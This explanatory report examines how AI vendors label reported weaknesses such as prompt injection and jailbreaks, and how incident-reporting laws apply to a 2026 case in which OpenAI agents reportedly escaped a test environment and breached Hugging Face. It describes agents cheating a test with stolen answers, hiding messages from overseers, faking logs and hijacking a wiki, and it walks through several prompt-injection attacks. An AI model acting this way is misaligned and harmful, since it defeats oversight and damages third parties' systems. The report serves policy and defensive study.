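Outside researchers often find a weakness in software and report it to the maker, or vendor, before any attacker exploits it. Vendors have a settled routine for weaknesses that they accept as vulnerabilities, but much of it may not apply if the vendor classifies the weakness as social engineering or a jailbreak instead.

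### How a report normally proceeds

Suppose a researcher buys the same email assistant as the wholesaler and finds that hidden text in a message can make the assistant send out customer records. The researcher tells the software company privately, so that criminals do not hear of the problem first. An engineer there tries to reproduce the attack and decides whether it reveals a vulnerability. If it does, the flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The company fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory. The researcher publishes the details, often after an agreed period such as 90 days. Many companies also pay the researcher a reward, known as a bug bounty.

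A CVE number matters because many organisations use scanning software that compares the programs they run with the CVE catalogue and warns them about known flaws. Large vendors issue CVE numbers for their own products, so the company with the most to lose from a public record usually decides first whether to create one, although a researcher can appeal within the CVE programme.

If the company closes the report as social engineering, nobody has to write a fix, customers' scanners find nothing and the researcher usually goes unpaid. The researcher can still publish, and has less reason to wait, because the company has said there is nothing to repair. If a criminal later uses the same trick, the wholesaler's lawyer can produce the report as evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack.

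### EchoLeak and the hidden text in Gemini

Microsoft followed the normal routine for EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract company data from Copilot by emailing an employee, even if the employee clicked on nothing. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

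On 11 June Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft assigned the number itself and described the flaw as "Ai command injection". Three days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act. Until 2024 Microsoft generally did not assign CVE numbers to flaws in its online services if customers had nothing to install, so a year or two earlier EchoLeak might not have received one, regardless of what it was called.

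Google, by contrast, declined to fix a reported weakness in its Gemini assistant. In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security firm FireTail, told Google that an email or calendar invitation could contain instructions in characters that Gemini can read but people cannot see, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on the report would not make its users less prone to such attacks, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* took this to mean that the responsibility fell on the user.

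EchoLeak could send data out with no help from the victim, whereas Google apparently thought the Gemini attack would do harm only if a person believed something false, such as a misleading summary of an email. But Gemini's users had less chance to become suspicious than people who receive a fraudulent phone call, because they could not see the hidden instruction and the false summary would come from an assistant they had reason to trust.

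FireTail tried the same technique on other chatbots, and BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it, while DeepSeek and Grok did not. This also makes Google's position look weaker, because Google could probably have reduced the risk too, whether or not it considered the attack social engineering.

An outsider's label for a weakness does not oblige the vendor to act. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes the weakness as a vulnerability that could lead to identity spoofing and data breaches. Google's own categories had more practical effect. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered some AI issues until October 2025, stated that a security vulnerability "requires a fix", while abuse risks were "often inherent to product features" and might need only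 protections against exploitation at scale.

Vendors also close reports for other reasons. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry instructions to GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor did not consider this a security issue because Workspace Trust, which asks programmers whether they trust the files they open, should deal with it. This answer makes the user responsible without mentioning social engineering. Tenable had already taken four weeks to find someone who would accept the report, because GitHub took reports only through a platform that Tenable could not use. TecnetOne, a security firm, describes four more Copilot reports that Microsoft dismissed because they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability.

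### Accepted reports that stay quiet

A vendor can also accept a report, pay for it and tell almost nobody. Security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to take over AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and obtained secret keys or access tokens each time. The agents worked on software projects and read comments and titles that strangers could write. All three companies paid him, but none issued a CVE number or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

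Anthropic received its report in October 2025, raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. It also added to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub at first called its weakness a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026. Google did not disclose what it paid.

Anthropic gave this weakness about the same severity rating as EchoLeak but left no public record of it for scanners to use. The omission may have mattered more than it would have for EchoLeak, because Microsoft repaired Copilot for everyone at once. Some users of these agents had locked their systems to an older version and would have to update them themselves, and without an advisory they might never learn that they should.

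The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing weaknesses in AI agents. This cannot fully explain why the vendors chose not to publish this kind of information, because they knew how to. EchoLeak had received a CVE number months before Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic, and three flaws in another Anthropic product, a server that connects AI systems to code repositories, also have CVE numbers.

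Google's refusal may have left the public better informed than these acceptances did. The press covered FireTail's findings within weeks of its report to Google, while users of Anthropic's agent waited months to hear about Guan's.

### What the reward programmes pay for

The rules for bug bounties show in advance how a vendor will treat a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Many of the policies excluded jailbreaks. The largest companies have more detailed rules:

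| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pays if a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent at least half the time | Outside the public programme, but a private one pays up to $50,000 for certain biological risks |
| Anthropic | Paid Guan $100 | Has paid for universal jailbreaks in special programmes, with rewards of up to $25,000 |
| Google | Pays if the attack causes harm such as leaking a victim's data or changing their account | Does not pay, but takes reports through a feedback tool in each product |
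| Microsoft | Pays if the attack affects the security of someone other than the attacker | Generally does not pay for harmful content alone, but takes reports through the same portal as security flaws |

OpenAI calls prompt injection a type of social engineering but still pays for reports of it. In March it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The "social engineering" label did not have the effect at OpenAI that it had at Google, because OpenAI had a programme for such reports.

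Requiring an attack to work at least half the time can exclude attacks that do serious harm. A criminal who sends a thousand emails, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, will still hijack about a hundred agents. The requirement makes sense for engineers, who need to reproduce a problem before repairing it.

Google's AI bug bounty program appears to exclude attacks that only change what the model writes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* suggests a broader exclusion, describing prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope under the rules that Google announced in October 2025. But under the same rules, Google rewards attacks that leak sensitive data or alter a victim's account, and prompt injection can do both. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples: a hidden prompt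 that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), two Google executives explain that reports about harmful content should go through the feedback tool because it records details, such as the model's version and the user's context, that Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour. The remedy is "long-term, model-wide safety training" rather than a quick repair. This is a reasonable way to collect data, but it offers researchers no payment and gives the public no way to tell whether anything has changed.

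The category also affects how much Microsoft pays for a report. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code, $12,000 for one that discloses information and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which it defines as manipulating a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. A prompt injection that leaks data could fit more than one category. Researchers get the highest award they qualify for, so they have a reason to argue about the category.

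Microsoft excludes attempts to make Copilot reveal its own standing instructions, and prompt injection that affects only the attacker. It also excludes types of weakness for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", which could cover a great deal while the investigation lasts. In early 2026 Microsoft ran a month-long programme for the product that EchoLeak had affected, and the programme's current rules also exclude problems that the company can deal with by changing the documentation instead of the product. GitHub pays for a demonstration that a stranger's text can influence Copilot's output only if the researcher shows a concrete consequence, such as access to someone else's code.

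The attack on the wholesaler's email assistant would probably qualify under the OpenAI, Google and Microsoft rules if it were reliable enough, because it sends a victim's data to a stranger. Making the assistant write a rude reply would not qualify under any of them. Under the written rules, whether a prompt injection qualifies now depends mainly on the consequences of the attack. Engineers have more discretion over cases like Gemini's, where the harm depends on what a deceived person does next.

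Companies treat jailbreaks differently, often paying for the most dangerous ones in private. OpenAI's public programme does not pay for jailbreaks that produce only bad language or information anyone could find with a search engine. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward, from $25,000 to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful questions) that defeats its biological safeguards. Accepted applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement, which is understandable when publication could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in a programme that lasted about a week in May 2025.

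Ordinary security flaws can still earn far more, which researchers will notice when deciding what to work on. OpenAI raised its rewards for these flaws in November 2026, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### Is there anything to patch?

Vendors have a serious argument for treating some AI weaknesses differently from ordinary bugs. When a researcher reports an ordinary bug, engineers can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak has no faulty code to change, so the company can train the model to refuse one wording, but another may still succeed. The training may also make the model refuse harmless questions. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps",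 among other conditions.

It can also be hard to say what counts as broken. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that a chatbot's specification may amount to responding helpfully, so an unhelpful answer is not necessarily a bug. A second attempt may not produce the same answer. If every successful wording of an attack received its own CVE number, the catalogue could fill with thousands of entries for one weakness.

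Security teams can also read only so many reports. Google's reward programme for open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in October 2026 because invalid AI-written reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. A narrow definition of a vulnerability helps reviewers reach the serious reports sooner.

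Prompt injection only partly fits this argument. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from a researcher at OWASP, a software security organisation. But David C still calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability. He considers comparing it with SQL injection "dangerous" because the comparison leads defenders to expect a complete cure.

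Many experienced web developers know that one correct technique removes SQL injection. If they think of prompt injection the same way, they may look for an equivalent technique, or buy a product that promises to be one, and then connect the model to sensitive systems. David C warns particularly against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The limits on a model's tools should come from ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. A company should also log failed attempts, since attackers usually need several tries. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the company should not use a language model for the task.

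The CVE catalogue may encourage the mistake David C describes. It lists EchoLeak under a general category for injection flaws, which it defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in a program's output. In SQL injection, which belongs to the same family, these elements are characters such as quotation marks. A prompt injection can consist of ordinary sentences, with no comparable elements to neutralise.

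David C's approach also answers much of the vendors' argument. A vendor that cannot fix the model can still fix the product around it, for example by preventing the wholesaler's assistant from sending records to an unknown address. Microsoft patched EchoLeak although nobody had solved prompt injection, and the patch was worth having even though researchers demonstrated a different attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. Having "no discrete patch" is a good reason not to promise that a model will never follow a stranger's instructions, but it doesn't justify leaving a known route to customers' data open.

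David C fears that companies will otherwise repeat the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had connected many websites to unprotected databases, and better practices became normal only after a decade of breaches.

### Legal protection for researchers

The label can also affect the researcher's legal position. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer.

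A vendor's reply does not decide whether the policy applies. Markopoulos was plainly looking for a security flaw, although Google concluded he had not found one. It is less clear whether the policy protects someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers or for advice that could harm a suicidal teenager, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue. A later administration can also withdraw it.

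Someone who tests a chatbot from their own account probably faces a greater risk from copyright law than from the CFAA. A company could accuse them of breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rule against bypassing access controls, as Microsoft accused the Storm-2139 group of doing. Most such tests are already hard to prosecute under the CFAA because of how the Supreme Court interpreted it in *Van Buren*.

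Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this prohibition, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another that would let researchers test generative AI for problems such as bias and harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime lawyers supported the idea, but the Librarian refused the exemption that October on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office accepted that such research was valuable but thought the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, including their terms of service and power to suspend accounts, and not from the copyright rule.

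This reasoning is some comfort to researchers because it suggests that many of their tests do not break the rule. But it leaves them without clear permission. Researchers looking for bias cannot rely on the exemption for security testing, even if they use similar methods.

Companies can fill part of this gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action. Microsoft's reward programme includes one. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for many companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, not to sue, and to relax terms of service that would otherwise prohibit the work. The promise covers only that company's systems, so a researcher who tests an agent that uses one firm's model and another firm's email service may need permission from both.

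### Reporting flaws that are not security bugs

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposes a way to handle reports that do not fit the usual security process. It uses the broader term "flaw", which covers security vulnerabilities, safety problems and other undesirable effects. A researcher would then not have to convince anyone that the problem counts as hacking before the report was read.

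They first propose a standard report form and rules of engagement for researchers. The form would identify the system and its version, describe how to reproduce the problem and say who it might harm. It could also record how often the problem appears, to account for randomness. Second, they propose that developers of general-purpose AI set up disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules. These programmes would not have to pay for every report.

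These changes would have helped Markopoulos only partly. Google read his report and understood what he had found, and a broader word would not have forced it to write a fix. A standard form would also do little about the large number of invalid reports, and might make them easier to generate with AI.

Third, Longpre and his co-authors propose shared infrastructure, including a coordination centre, to pass reports to every developer whose system may have the same flaw. Individual vendors cannot solve this problem alone, because a jailbreak discovered in one company's model often works on others. The hidden-text weakness also affected at least three companies' chatbots, and it is currently largely up to the researcher to find and persuade each company.

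## Which labels trigger a duty to report an AI incident?

Vendors largely decide whether a researcher has found a vulnerability. They have less freedom after an incident, because several laws define which events a company must report. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions, because OpenAI's agents obtained private data but did not kill or injure anyone.

### Critical safety incidents in California

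California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

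Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

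A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user.

The injury thresholds exclude many incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report any of the more than 80 losses of control that it allegedly disclosed to California's Attorney General. Similarly, if a spy stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would have no duty to report the theft unless somebody was injured as a result.

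### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these categories to the break-in soon after OpenAI disclosed it. Three of the four require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, so only the deception category could apply. They found doubts about every element of that category.

The first element is deception of the developer. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they might just have used every available means to complete the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

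The evidence of deception is stronger now. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's later investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes from a talk by OpenAI staff in August that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents seem to have acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, which suggests they were not hiding much, but OpenAI's monitoring did not pick this out from millions of other records.

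The second element concerns the evaluation. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had not planned for the models to deceive its staff or attack a real company.

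The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the financial harm was limited, and that an incident without injuries is far from one with mass casualties. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities also increases the risk to some extent. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. Küsters adds that after OpenAI reset the agents' message board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The statute requires the incident to demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, not to cause one, so a regulator could reasonably have decided either way.

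The effect on Hugging Face matters little here because the category concerns what a model does to its own developer. It would exclude an agent that hacked ten companies but kept accurate logs, and it might include one that falsified its logs without ever leaving OpenAI's network.

The state has taken the narrow view. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR's report was published, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His statement does not bind a court, but it would make it awkward for the state to penalise OpenAI for not reporting the incident.

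The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, a machine-written entry in its incident database, classifies the same event as an "AI Incident". That label creates no duties, so the database can define the term broadly. By contrast, a large developer that fails to make a report required by SB 53 risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

### What a report would have contained

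Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, California might not have learned much. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public probably learned more from OpenAI's announcement than the state would have learned from a report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

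Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short statement would leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The last question has become very important because California's lawsuit relies on warning signs from May and early July.

SB 53 also imposes a duty that applies even if nobody classifies an event as an incident. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* states that these summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The summaries could alert the state to an escape if the developer assessed its implications.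 But Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip an assessment, or do it less rigorously, if the law sets no minimum standard. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. OpenAI had welcomed this kind of convergence on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, when *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described the three states' laws as helping the country towards a "common baseline". A common definition means companies don't have to classify the same event three times. It also means that if the narrow reading is right in California, the other two states will probably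 not receive a report either. New York's shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours applies only to events that meet the definition.

### Attempts to widen the definition

SB 53 is narrow partly because of lobbying. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53 as a compromise. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further to address opposition, including by "narrowing and refining various definitions", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

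Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested, which fits the attack much better than deception does. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could still have used the best argument it has under SB 53.

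OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

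This definition requires neither injury nor deception, and the Hugging Face break-in clearly fits it. It also covers conduct that could have caused a breach but did not. However, it apparently excludes an agent that deletes a company's public web pages or takes its website offline, because neither act compromises confidential information.

Some people suspected OpenAI's motives in asking California for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that the cost of more monitoring would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. He also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that small firms often could not afford such costs.

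As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have amended the definition. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. The two laws that Newsom signed in September deal with audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029.

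Newsom then ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

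Legislators will have to choose a new trigger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena, more specifically, would require reports of events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability, or failures of a developer's safeguards. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

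The main argument for a broader reporting trigger is persuasive. Nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much an incident reveals about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. A law that requires reports only when these facts are established would need developers to establish them before investigating. A broader trigger would bring in more trivial reports, but Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could submit less urgent ones in periodic, aggregated form.

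### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

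This definition is broader than California's because it includes harm to a single person's health and breaches of rights, and does not require deception. But one of these harms must still occur.

The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market, so Article 73 did not apply to the break-in.

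Article 55(1)(c) is more relevant. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in July that whether the break-in was a serious incident would depend on its consequences, some of which the companies were still investigating. If the agents obtained Europeans' personal data, for instance, a regulator could argue that this breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. Hugging Face might also call the damage to its servers serious harm to property.

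The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, strengthens the case for reporting. It gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, expressly including cyberattacks. The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code is voluntary, so it cannot add to that definition, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so five days would have given it until 25 July. There appears to be no public information on whether it reported to the AI Office.

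Küsters, who works at the German think tank cep, argues that the incident probably falls outside the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, and in Küsters's view Article 55 covers only models already on the market. He considers this gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before they release a model.

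The duty to report arguably also covers incidents before a model's release. The Act's preamble refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, and development mostly happens before release. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. The Code also expects signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

In its announcement, which KQED quotes, OpenAI named the agents' models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already out. If it was on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on Article 2(8) for that model's part in the attack. The AI Office could still accept that testing a released model with its safeguards switched off was development work.

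The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably would not help the AI Office. The Act defines such testing as something a provider does on purpose to collect data about a system's performance, but OpenAI's test moved into the real world by accident.

Küsters seems right about the research model if a court reads Article 2(8) literally. He recommends that the AI Office clarify how companies should report incidents in pre-release tests. He compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and ordinary flights. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for failing to report in July anyway, because its powers to enforce these rules began only on 2 August 2026.

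### Laws about the breach instead of the attacker

Older reporting laws place the duty on the organisation that suffered a breach. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. HSF Kramer points out that this definition has never required a human attacker. The organisation responsible for the data must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It can add details later.

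If the wholesaler were in the EU and the 4,000 leaked customer records identified individuals, the GDPR would almost certainly require it to notify the regulator. This would be true whether the cause was a hacker, a trick, a careless clerk or a badly designed assistant. The regulator might consider the cause later, when deciding whether the wholesaler's security had been good enough.

For the Hugging Face attack, the duty to report would fall on Hugging Face if the GDPR applied to the affected data. In July the company was still working out whether the agents had obtained any customer or partner data. OpenAI would have had its own duty if its agents had accessed personal data in OpenAI's systems without permission, but not for their access to data in another company's systems.

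California's data breach law also puts the duty on the organisation that held the data. It applies when an "unauthorized person" acquires certain personal information about residents. Hugging Face could have argued that the law did not apply because software is not a person. That argument would probably have failed, because the agents sent what they took to computers that people controlled, and OpenAI is a person in law.

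The EU's NIS2 directive requires providers of important services, including many cloud companies, to report an incident if it could severely disrupt their services, cause them serious financial loss or do considerable damage to others. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. According to HSF Kramer, these duties are the same whether a human or an AI system carried out the attack.

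The attacker's apparent motive has some effect on the duty to report. The first warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, the events that a 2024 EU regulation counts as significant also include a successful intrusion that is "suspectedly malicious" and could cause severe disruption. Hugging Face had been treating the agents as an attacker for days before its chief executive said that OpenAI had meant no harm. A company in this position should therefore report what it suspects at the time, even if a more innocent explanation emerges later.

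The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. These duties were not yet in force when the Hugging Face attack happened. If it happened today, they might apply to the maker of the package-downloading software whose previously unknown flaw let the agents out of OpenAI's test environment.

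The maker could dispute this, because the Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents exploited the flaw inside OpenAI's own systems, in a test that OpenAI had started. If "misaligned" means that nobody involved was malicious, the maker may not have to report the flaw as an actively exploited vulnerability. The Act's definition of a severe incident doesn't require a malicious actor, so the maker might still have to report the event as a severe incident. The choice between "malicious" and "misaligned" could therefore affect a legal duty, but that duty would fall on the maker, not on OpenAI or Hugging Face.

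A manufacturer has less room to argue about the word "vulnerability", which the Act defines as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If the maker of the wholesaler's assistant sold it as a product in the EU, the company would have to report the flaw once criminals had begun to use the trick, even if it had closed a researcher's report as social engineering.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in which its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover this incident either. OpenAI reportedly classed its agents' use of the wiki as a misalignment finding rather than a security incident.

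This account of OpenAI's classification is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what the company's staff decided or why. The independent investigation of OpenAI's agents by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research does not establish this either. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May. They had also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problems.

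The label "misalignment finding" may well be accurate, since nobody had attacked OpenAI and the most useful lesson for its researchers was probably about how the models behaved. But when agents take over a stranger's website, it is also a security incident for the website's owner, so both labels can apply.

Changing OpenAI's internal label would probably not have created a duty to report under any of these laws. The duty in SB 53 depends on injury, catastrophe or deception. If the wiki held personal data, its operator would have had the GDPR duty. The label could still affect who found out. A company that declares a security incident usually follows a procedure that includes identifying and notifying those affected, whereas a research finding may stay within the team that studies model behaviour.

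The operator of a dormant website may not notice a break-in. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the responsible organisation becomes aware of a breach, and NIS2 works in a similar way. The developer may therefore know about a break-in without having to report it, while the victim that would have to report it is unaware. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached about its models' break-ins had noticed them. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it, and current law gives nobody a reliable way to find out.

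On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Such a law would be most useful if it required the developer to tell the victim as well as the government. It would also need to define a reportable event by what the agents did to other people's systems. If it covered only "security incidents", companies could avoid reporting by calling the same event something else.

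### The break-in under each law

The results below are for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who must report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury in specified cases, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Developer of the frontier model | Not reportable, according to a state official, though the deception category is arguable |
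| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition as California | Developer of the frontier model | Same doubts as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Does not apply |
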